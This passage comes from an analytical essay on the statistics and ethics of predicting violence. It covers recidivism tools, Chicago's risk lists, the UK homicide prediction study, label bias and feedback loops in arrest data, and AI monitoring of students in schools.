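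The problem is starker for rare crimes. When p is small, p / (1 − p) is almost the same as p, so if PPV and sensitivity are equal across two groups, the ratio of their false positive rates is close to the ratio of their base rates. Men commit roughly nine times as many murders as women. A murder classifier with the same PPV and sensitivity for both sexes would therefore flag harmless men about nine times as often as harmless women. Many people would accept this disparity between men and women but not between two ethnic groups, although the arithmetic is the same.

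### COMPAS against untrained people

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether COMPAS was accurate enough to justify debate about it. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to predict whether Broward County defendants would be arrested again. Each person read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal history, but not race.

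The majority answer of 20 people for each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The untrained people produced a racial gap similar to that of COMPAS, with a false positive rate of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. Telling another 400 people the defendants' race made little difference.

Dressel and Farid then built a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was also right 67% of the time. Their paper had suggested that COMPAS used the 137 items on its questionnaire for this score. Northpointe, by then called Equivant, replied that it used six inputs. The correction is fair, but it makes the long questionnaire look even less useful for this purpose.

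The result seems to contradict the reviews that found tools better than people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) explains much of the difference. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether it was right, which let them learn how common new arrests were. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback. When Lin and colleagues withheld it, people did worse than the algorithms, especially at predicting violence, which they expected far too often. They also did worse when the descriptions contained more information, as real case files do.

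A chatbot company has little reason to find the two-variable model encouraging, because the model used age, which the company may have to guess, and the number of previous convictions, which it doesn't know.

### Ranking people in Chicago

Most of these tools predict common outcomes, such as any new arrest. In 2013, Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of a much rarer outcome, being involved in a killing. The early version relied mainly on networks of people arrested together, because people arrested with someone who was later murdered had a much higher risk themselves.

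*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people. Over the next year, Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. People on the list had about a 0.7% chance of being killed, roughly 47 times the city average. That is impressive by the standards of most risk tools, but the list missed more than 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed that year.

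The list doesn't seem to have protected the people on it, who were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were, however, nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to use the list, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that some had used it to find suspects after a shooting. If so, the arrests reflect police attention as well as people's behaviour. The department later extended the scores to several hundred thousand people and dropped the programme in 2019.

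The strongest result of this kind also comes from Chicago. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used 20 years of police records on 643,975 people. They described each person with more than 1,400 facts, including their arrests, the times they had been a victim, and the same information about people involved with them in earlier incidents. They then used a gradient boosting machine to estimate who would be shot in the next 18 months. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

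Of the 500 people with the highest scores, almost 17% were shot. That is 19 times the rate among everyone with recent police contact and 106 times the rate for all Chicagoans. Compared with the whole city, being in the top 500 has a likelihood ratio of about 130, far above the 9 for the suicide models in Spittal and colleagues' review. The result is a proper forecast because the researchers tested the model on a later period not used to train it, using only facts available beforehand.

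Heller and colleagues' model predicts who will be shot rather than who will shoot. They chose victims because police in Chicago often make no arrest for a shooting. A model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to catch, and nobody could check how well it identified shooters who were never arrested. Gunshot victims usually end up in the records, whoever they are. The researchers make the same criticism of the Philadelphia model, which predicted homicide charges.

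The choice seems to have worked, because the model did not overestimate the average risk of young Black men, even though they appear in police records more than other people do. The racial mix of the people it predicted would be shot almost exactly matched that of the people who were shot. Heller and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the model fair in every sense, citing the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. The model can rank individuals wrongly within a group, and it cannot score people without a police record. It produced a score for 78% of the Black men who were shot, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups.

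It also misses most victims. Chicago had 4,244 victims in the 18 months, and the 500 people with the highest scores included about 85 of them, or 2%. Among the 4,244 people with the highest scores, the complex model found about 10% more victims than an ordinary linear regression, a difference of 45 people. This implies that it found roughly 500 victims, or about 12% of the city's total.

Heller and colleagues want cities to use the scores for social services and warn against using them for policing. They calculate that a programme that halved the risk for the 500 people with the highest scores would pay for itself if it cost up to $190,900 per person. An offer of a job and therapy does little harm to the five out of six who would not have been shot even without it. It also suits the people on the list because they are the ones in danger. A list of predicted killers with the same PPV would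 be harder to use because the potential victims would not be on it.

### The British homicide project

In 2021 the prime minister's office asked the Ministry of Justice whether sharing more police data could help the probation service identify people who would commit serious violence. The resulting study was called the Homicide Prediction Project. The public learned of it in April 2025, when The Guardian reported on documents that the civil liberties group Statewatch had obtained under freedom of information law. By then the ministry had renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", as Computing reported in *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data*.

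The documents started a dispute about whose data the ministry had used. Statewatch's *Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* cites an agreement under which Greater Manchester Police would share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. According to Statewatch, the data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. It also included "health markers" for mental illness, addiction, self-harm, suicide and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power".

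The ministry had given a narrower account in its reply to an earlier request, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (Ministry of Justice, 2023). It said that the study covered only people with at least one conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015, and that the ministry had acquired police data only for them. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone with a conviction may also be in police files as a victim or for self-harm. The numbers are harder to reconcile. In the finished study, data from two police forces covered 8.4% of the 274,811 people, or about 23,000, far below the range in the agreement.

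The ministry and Statewatch also disagreed about the purpose of the work. The ministry wrote in 2023 that it was for research only and would not directly lead to operational changes. Statewatch pointed out that the documents referred to "future operationalisation". A year later, the ministry refused to answer most of a follow-up request because too little had changed, and said it had carried out no internal reviews (*Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024)).

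The ministry published the results on 16 December 2025. The study by Setchi and colleagues predicts convictions for any non-sexual violence that caused death or serious harm, not just murder, and excludes driving offences. It covers nine years, from 2015 to the start of 2024. Even with this broad definition and long period, only 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted of such an offence.

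Setchi and colleagues tested several models and preferred an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each variable so that a person can see what raised a score. Among people whose data was not used to train it, 18% of flagged men and 4.5% of flagged women had the outcome. Both figures are well above the base rates, but most of the people flagged did not have it. The model classified 93.5% of the men correctly, whereas flagging nobody would have classified about 95.5% correctly.

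The sensitive health data added little predictive power, despite the controversy it caused the ministry. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men, and the only strong one for women was psychological problems, including depression. Setchi and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real finding or a result of poor data, because offenders had supplied much of the information themselves. It is consistent with the finding that earlier self-harm only weakly predicted later violence among the Swedish patients.

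Criminal history and behaviour in prison were much more useful. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. Adding local police data did not improve the model, and the new method was only slightly better than ordinary logistic regression. On the ministry's main measure, the new method scored 0.139 for men and logistic regression scored 0.137, compared with 0.045 for random scores.

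The study excluded anyone who spent 90% or more of the nine years in custody, which may have distorted the results. As written, this rule would remove a man who killed someone in the first 11 months and then stayed in prison, and such men are among those a probation officer would most want to identify. The rule also depends on how long each person later spent in custody, which nobody using the tool to make a prediction would know.

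Setchi and colleagues compared false positive rates for five ethnic groups and found them similar "once controlled for differences in prevalence and variable distributions". But different base rates produced the gap in Broward County, so a check that adjusts for them cannot detect the inequality ProPublica complained about. Statewatch also objects to the data itself, because Black people and people from poor areas are overrepresented in it.

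The ministry describes the study as research, not a tool in use. The study recommends adding prison behaviour to future risk scores and considering the newer type of model for them, so parts of the project may reach probation officers even if no separate tool for predicting murder is launched. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* counted 9,420 assessments with the existing system in one week, and reported that the government planned to replace it with a new digital tool in 2026.

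### The European ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and breaking the Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not this ban.

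The ban would presumably cover the law firm Wiggin's example of a police force that predicts crime only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It does not cover systems that help a person assess someone from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. It also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the provision falls well short of a complete ban on crime prediction.

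The ban's reach therefore depends largely on the word "solely". A system that gives every user a violence score based on age, moods and reading habits comes close to what the article describes. A system that sends a reviewer a man's message saying he will burn down a particular warehouse tonight would be easier to defend, because it works from a fact about a possible crime. Tools that use a person's convictions to support a probation officer's decision may also fall outside the ban, but the Act treats them as high-risk, with separate requirements for testing, records and human oversight.

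## What arrest and outcome records leave out

The risk tools that courts and probation officers use treat a new arrest or conviction as a new offence, because nobody has a complete list of crimes and the people who committed them. A model trained on arrests learns to predict arrests, so it can do well in a test and still be bad at predicting violence.

An online alert system would also have this problem. In addition, the company may never find out what the people it didn't flag went on to do. And once the police act on an alert, nobody can tell what would have happened if they hadn't acted.

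### Crimes without an arrest

American police "clear" a crime when they arrest someone for it, or when they identify a suspect but can't arrest him, for example because he is dead. The table combines 2024 clearance rates from the FBI's *Reported Crimes in the Nation Quick Stats* (2025) with the share of rapes and sexual assaults that were reported to the police, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, a summary of the national victim survey.

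| Crime | Share that police learn of | Share of those that police clear | Cleared per 100 crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Nearly all | 61.4% | About 61 |
| Rape | 24% | 27.2% | About 7 |
| Arson | Unknown | 28.1% | 28 at most |

The figure for rape is rough because the survey uses a wider definition, and it would be about 13 using the 2023 reporting rate of 46%. The survey doesn't cover arson, so nobody knows how many deliberate fires are mistaken for accidents.

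Suppose 100 men in a city will each commit one rape next year, and a perfect tool flags exactly those 100. If police arrest seven of them, a test against arrest records would give the tool a PPV of 7%. A far worse tool that flagged only those seven would have a PPV and a sensitivity of 100% on the same test.

Arrest records miss some offenders more often than others, so a model trained on them may rank people's risk in the wrong order. If police caught offenders at random, the model would underestimate everyone's risk but might still rank people roughly correctly. From 2020 to 2024, killings of Black people were 25 percentage points less likely to be solved than killings of white people, according to the CSG Justice Center's *How State Policymakers Can Increase Violent Crime Solve Rates*. People who killed Black victims were therefore more likely to be wrongly counted as harmless in the data.

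Clearance rates also change over time. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) estimates in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* that police cleared about 66.5% of murders in 2025, up from about 50% in 2021 and 2022. A model trained on 2021 arrests would underestimate the share of people police arrested for murder in 2025, even if people had become no more violent.

### Two men with the same record

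Giving a model more information can make this problem worse. In an invented example, two areas each have 500 frequent offenders, who commit ten offences a year, and 500 occasional offenders, who commit two. Police make an arrest for 20% of offences in the first area and 5% in the second, but the areas are otherwise identical. The last two rows describe men whom police arrested at least once in the first year.

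| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders arrested in the first year | 446 of 500 | 201 of 500 |
| Occasional offenders arrested in the first year | 180 of 500 | 49 of 500 |
| Average offences in the second year | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Chance of arrest in the second year | 74% | 34% |

An arrest is stronger evidence of frequent offending in the lightly policed area, because a man there usually has to commit many offences before police catch him. In the second year, the arrested men from the heavily policed area commit slightly fewer offences than those from the lightly policed area but are more than twice as likely to be arrested again. A model that used each man's area would predict arrests better than one that didn't, but it would rank the two groups in the wrong order for offending.

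*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that a model trained on arrests can predict offending better when some information is left out. Leaving out a characteristic generally helps if, after accounting for the other information in the model, it is linked to arrest in one direction and to offending in the other. In the paper's simulations, leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour and worsened them when it had a large effect. Developers can measure a characteristic's link with arrest, but they usually have to guess its link with offending because they don't have data on offending.

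Researchers often test risk tools only on arrests for violence, since police have more discretion over drug and traffic offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used police records from 16 American states for 2007 to 2016 to check how well this works. It covered crimes with one victim and one offender, including about 9,000 murders and 103,000 rapes. Within each state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

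Many critics of risk tools would expect the opposite. Fogliato and colleagues found that much of the gap arose because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. They suggest that these forces may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The study covers only crimes that police knew about, so the result might not hold for all offences. Arrest rates also varied so much by place and type of crime that the researchers doubted whether arrests were a reliable measure of violent offending.

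Dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate can correct for missing offences. If police make ten arrests for a type of crime and a quarter of offences lead to an arrest, there were about 40 offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate these rates for different groups in Harris County, Texas. This can correct the total for a group, but it can't identify who committed the other 30 offences, and a model needs that information to learn what those people have in common.

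### Feedback in predictive policing

Arrest data become even less reliable if a model's predictions affect where police look for crime. The best-known demonstration is Lum and Isaac's simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared the city's 2010 drug arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two mostly poor, non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

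Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. The algorithm assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. It would have sent police to the areas that already had the most arrests, and Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime, the predictions became steadily more concentrated on the same places.

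The estimates assume that people commit drug crimes near home. Lum and Isaac replied to criticism of this assumption in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded crimes involved possession, and that the feedback would occur even if their map of drug use was wrong. They are correct, but the 20% was also an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop could work without showing how strong it would be in Oakland.

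*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically, using one officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance that he visits an area equals its share of the crimes on record, and each crime he finds there adds to that share. If he has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, he eventually spends all his time in B. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of his visits depends on chance and on the starting records, so the records never show that the rates are equal.

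Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents can report them wherever the officer is. If reports have weight w and the officer's discoveries have weight 1 − w, the model implies that the long-run share of visits to A, called x, satisfies:

x / (1 − x) = 10 × [(1 − w)x + w] / (11 × [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w])

The right-hand side is the ratio of new records from A to new records from B. Once the system settles, this ratio has to match the ratio of visits.

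| Weight given to residents' reports | Share of visits to area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The correct share is 48%. The loop is therefore severe for crimes that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, but mild when reports have even half the weight. Police usually learn of murder, rape and arson through a body, a victim or a fire, so this kind of loop should affect those crimes much less.

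Crime reports have their own biases. Victims of violence in American cities reported about 38% of the crimes against them to the police from 2020 to 2023, compared with 51% in rural areas, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (2025). *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

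Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high recorded crime, also produced feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. They also describe a controlled trial in Los Angeles in which the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. The trial didn't test what happens after years of retraining the algorithm, and the analysts may have had the same biases as the algorithm.

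An online alert system could create a feedback loop that affects people instead of places. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 users, another 1,000 unflagged users are just like them, and 5% of each group own an illegal gun. Police visit the flagged users, find half of their illegal guns and make 25 arrests. They don't visit the unflagged users, so they make no arrests in that group. If the company then used arrests as labels, it would train the classifier to treat its own arbitrary choices as correct.

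### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Court records show whether police rearrested a defendant whom a judge released before trial, but nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions, an example from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Doctors have called a similar problem verification bias since 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only the patients who worry a doctor get a definitive test, nobody knows how many of the others are ill.

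Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge detains 60 of them because of things that aren't in the data, such as their behaviour in court, and releases 40. Four of the 40 commit a violent offence, so the recorded rate for that score is 10%. If half of the 60 would also have committed one if released, the true rate is 34%. A court that relied on the records and released all 100 would therefore see 34 violent offences instead of the ten it expected.

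Without further information, the true rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the detained people would have been violent, to 64%, if all of them would have been. Researchers can narrow this range if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge will release many people whom a strict judge would have detained, which shows what such people do when they are free. Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in a 2018 study of bail in New York, and *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) calculates limits on what would happen if judges there released everyone. But some defendants are so alarming that every judge detains them, and their outcomes remain unknown. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can check.

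*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that this problem doesn't help the case for risk tools. If the detained people really are much more dangerous, judges are already identifying them without a tool. If a tool can't predict better than judges among the people they release, a court has little reason to trust it for the people they detain. This is a good argument against buying a mediocre tool, but we still don't know what the detained people would have done.

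Bail records lack outcomes for the people who seemed most dangerous, while records of online alerts lack them mainly for people who seemed safe. If a company flags 1,000 of its million users and reviewers find real threats in 100 of those cases, it can report that 10% of its alerts were correct, but it doesn't know how many threats it missed. It can't easily find out by checking a sample of the other users, either. The murder classifier in the earlier example missed only five murderers among about 990,000 unflagged people, so investigators would have to check about 200,000 of them to expect to find one.

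Retraining a model only on reviewed cases can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the training data include outcomes only for the people the model accepts, and all of them succeed. Because the data contain no failures, the best fit is always the most confident prediction of success the model can make.

### Alerts that change the outcome

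In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. His name was on the city's list of people likely to be involved in violence, as Lum and Isaac describe. If someone stays out of trouble after such a visit, the records don't show whether the warning deterred them or was unnecessary.

The table compares two invented systems that each send police to 100 people. The good system finds many people who are about to attack someone, and police visits stop nine in ten of them from doing so. The useless system finds only harmless people.

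| | Good system | Useless system |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have attacked without a visit | 40 | 0 |
| Attacks that visits prevented | 36 | 0 |
| Attacks that happened anyway | 4 | 0 |
| People who did not attack | 96 | 100 |
| PPV according to the records | 4% | 0% |
| Claimed success rate if every quiet outcome counts as a prevented attack | 96% | 100% |

A critic who looked only at the records would conclude that 96% of the good system's alerts were false, although the true figure was 60%. A company that counted every quiet outcome as a success would rate the useless system above the good one. Both mistakes are easy to make because nobody can observe the figures in the first two rows of the table.

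Retraining on these outcomes would damage the good system. Suppose it had correctly learned to flag messages that name a victim and a date. After the visits, 36 of the 40 people who wrote such messages would appear in the data as harmless. The next version would give those messages less weight, even though they had been the best warning of an attack.

Arrests can also make a useless system look good if police visit someone it flagged and find drugs or an unlicensed gun. Finding these would show that the person had broken the law, but not that he was going to attack anyone.

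The evidence police find can still help settle some cases. If they discover a rifle, a map of a school and a diary entry naming the day, the alert was almost certainly right about the person's intent. Researchers could reasonably count such cases separately from visits that turned up only an angry message. But some of those people would have changed their minds, as George Sodini did at the gym on his first attempt, so the count would overstate the number of prevented attacks.

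### Misreading dialect

Some classifiers make more mistakes with one group's language than with another's. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that programs trained on widely used collections of abusive tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Much of the problem came from the human raters, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Ignorance of a dialect can also cause the opposite error, as it did with the students who labelled the Chicago tweets.

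Language models understand dialects much better than those programs did, but they can still judge a writer unfairly. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted speakers of African American English more often and sentenced them to death more often, although nobody had mentioned race. GPT-4 and the other models they tested are now old, so a 2026 model may behave differently. A company could repeat the test cheaply by rewriting the same threats and jokes in several dialects and comparing the scores.

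Outcome records might not reveal that a classifier wrongly flags one group more often than another. Suppose it flags 2% of harmless users who write in one dialect and 1% of those who write in another. For every 100,000 harmless users in each group, that is 2,000 people in the first and 1,000 in the second. If police visit them all and make an arrest in 10% of cases because they find something illegal, the company would see the same arrest rate for both groups. It might conclude that the classifier was fair, although it had sent police to twice as many harmless people in the first group.

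### Testing an online alert

The data for evaluating a system usually come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Statistical methods can reduce the errors this causes, but an online alert system would need a test designed in advance.

The most informative test would be for the company to score every user, hide the scores from reviewers, and take no action based on them. After a year, an independent group would compare the scores with police, court and death records to see what flagged people do when nobody intervenes. With a million users and 50 murderers, all of them identified, the test could measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about eight percentage points. But police would identify only about 30 of the 50, so the test would still be limited by what arrest records leave out.

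The ethical objection is severe, because the company would have messages in which people announced attacks and would do nothing about them. It could still act on threats that users reported, but it would then have to leave the people it stopped out of the results, and they might include the easiest cases to predict. Running the software on old messages would not withhold help from anyone, because the outcomes have already happened. It would still require linking many people's private messages to criminal records, probably without their consent, and the results might not apply to the way people write now.

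A company could instead vary its response at random near the threshold. If it normally refers people who score above 80, it could toss a coin to decide whether to refer each person who scores between 78 and 82. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people it did not refer committed a violent offence, compared with 60 of the 10,000 it did refer. The referrals would have prevented about 40 offences, or one for every 250 referrals. Unlike silent running, this design measures the effect of the response, but only for people who score near the threshold.

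The objection to the test is that a coin toss would decide who gets a visit from the police and whose potential victim gets protection. The potential victims would not have agreed to take part and might not know about the test. The best defence is that a threshold of 80 is already somewhat arbitrary, and nobody knows whether a visit does more good than harm to someone who scores 79 or 81. That defence would not apply to a man who has named his victim and bought a gun, so the company would have to exclude him from the test. The test would also have to be very large to measure an effect on murder. If 0.45% of unreferred people would kill someone, as in the earlier example, and referral prevented half the murders, researchers would need more than 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

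Companies could start publishing counts without running an experiment. Useful counts would include how many people the software flagged, how many of them reviewers referred to the police, how many visits the police made, and how often the police found a weapon and a plan, found nothing, or injured someone. Whenever police identified an attacker, the company could check whether he had used its service and whether the software had flagged him beforehand. This would give a rough estimate of sensitivity, but only for attackers whom police catch and can link to an account.

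Publishing counts does the least harm of the three, but in a small town with one referral, neighbours might still work out who it was. Companies would therefore need to combine figures for large areas and delay publication. Publishing counts could also lead companies to refer too many people, because the news will cover attackers whom the software missed but probably not harmless people whom police questioned about their messages. The counts therefore need to include those people too.

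## Alerts in use: school software and chatbots

Companies that scan messages publish few such counts, but American school districts are public bodies, so reporters can request their records. Many districts use software that looks for signs of both self-harm and violence, and their records give some idea of what happens when one system does both.

### School monitoring software

Schools have turned to this software because of youth suicide and a shortage of money and staff, according to *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a commentary from RAND, an American research organisation. The products, from companies such as Bark, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, generally run in the background on the devices and accounts that schools give to students.

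Gaggle uses AI to check what students type, send and search for, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has inundated district*. It looks for signs that students may hurt themselves or others, and for other concerns, such as nudity. The company has people review flagged material and contacts the school about anything that seems serious. A principal or another administrator then decides whether to talk to the student, ring the parents or call the police.

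In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 88% of American teachers said their school tracked students' online activity, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That figure includes software that doesn't look for signs of suicide risk or violence. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found 14 companies that sell online surveillance to schools. Twelve monitor students around the clock, and ten use AI to flag activity (UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*). The researchers did not examine whether the products prevent suicides or shootings.

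Alongside, a chatbot that schools offer to students, combines the two kinds of alert. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, a program screens everything a student types for self-harm, suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone, abuse and harassment. If it finds something, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. A student who says yes can choose from answers such as "thinking of hurting myself" and "thinking of hurting someone else". If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check.

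Asking the student is an easy way to get information that the original message doesn't contain. But if the answer suggests a serious risk, the next steps are taken from suicide prevention. The chatbot gives a questionnaire such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, suggests a crisis line and helps the student write a safety plan, while the school's staff receive an alert. If the student wants to hurt a classmate, the plan would also have to protect the classmate, and someone other than the student would be better placed to write that part.

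### False alarms in Lawrence, Kansas

The best public figures on Gaggle's accuracy come from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025) analysed records released by the school district for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

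By the officials' judgement, the PPV was a little over one in three. This isn't terrible for a system that only prompts an adult to take a look, but much worse than the military suicide classifier, for which raters agreed with about two alerts in three. The comparison is rough because Gaggle looks for more kinds of trouble. The Lawrence figure also measures only whether officials thought an alert deserved attention. Nobody followed the students to find out who came to harm, and the number of students in danger that Gaggle missed is unknown.

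Some of Gaggle's mistakes were crude. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, said that it had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". The Twitter classifiers that confused charity workers with patients made a similar error. In another case, the principal's office called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from the students' accounts, so only copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong.

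Gaggle produced nearly 190 alerts in its first few weeks in the district, many of them outside school hours, and the superintendent apologised to staff who had not had enough training to handle them. Officials later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. That probably helped the staff, but the district couldn't tell whether it had also lost some true alerts, because it didn't know which students were in danger.

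In 2025 current and former students sued the district in federal court. They accuse it of "drag-net searches and seizures" of students' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. School officials have said the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Fifty such cases would be about 4% of the 1,200 alerts, but the officials may have counted over a longer period.

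Other districts have very different alert rates. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to an investigation in Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. Arts students may be unhappier than others, which could explain the higher share, but they also write more stories. One student at the school had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

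A counsellor in Vancouver defended even the false alarms, because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. That is a fair defence when a false alarm leads to a chat with a counsellor, but not when it leads to a police cell or a psychiatric ward.

### What schools do with an alert

In Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. The Act is a state law that lets the authorities force a psychiatric examination on someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some of those students may be alive because of it. But the figure only counts adults' decisions and doesn't measure whether the examinations helped. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that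 many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging.

Lawrence is a much smaller district, yet Gaggle sent it alerts at more than ten times Polk's yearly rate. Differences between students in Kansas and Florida presumably don't explain a gap that large. The two districts may have used different settings, or Polk's officers may have counted only the alerts that schools passed on to them. Either way, the number of alerts is a poor measure of danger.

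An alert about violence can do harm faster. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account. They had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle flagged the message. The police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother said they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at another school.

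It was reasonable for software to show that message to an adult. The rest of the conversation was also available, and it explained the joke. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which leaves little time to find out whether a threat is serious. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". Gaggle can't make a school do that, though, and since it sells alerts to thousands of districts, it should expect some of them to call the police.

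A quick response may sometimes be right. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, but a rival product, Lightspeed Alert, had already detected it. A student journalist said that adults took the two away about five minutes later. We don't know whether they would have hurt the teacher, and we usually can't know when someone intervenes.

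### Evidence that school monitoring saves lives

The companies and many educators say that monitoring saves lives. Some of their evidence is anecdotal, and a good anecdote deserves some weight. If a girl writes at midnight that she has taken pills and an alert gets an ambulance to her house, the alert has probably done some good. But such stories can't show how many lives a product saves in total, or whether spending the money on school counsellors would have saved more.

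The strongest statistical claim is about Beacon, GoGuardian's product for detecting suicide risk. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon steadily with 1,236 other counties, based on suicide data from 2018 to 2022. The study used difference-in-differences, which checks whether the gap between two groups changes after one of them adopts something new. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained after adjustments for population and region.

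This is better evidence than a list of alerts because it measures deaths. But counties don't adopt software at random. A district that buys Beacon and keeps paying for it may also have hired counsellors or reopened its schools sooner, and the method can't separate Beacon's effect from the effects of other changes in those counties at the same time. Most counties also have few youth suicides, so their rates vary a lot from year to year.

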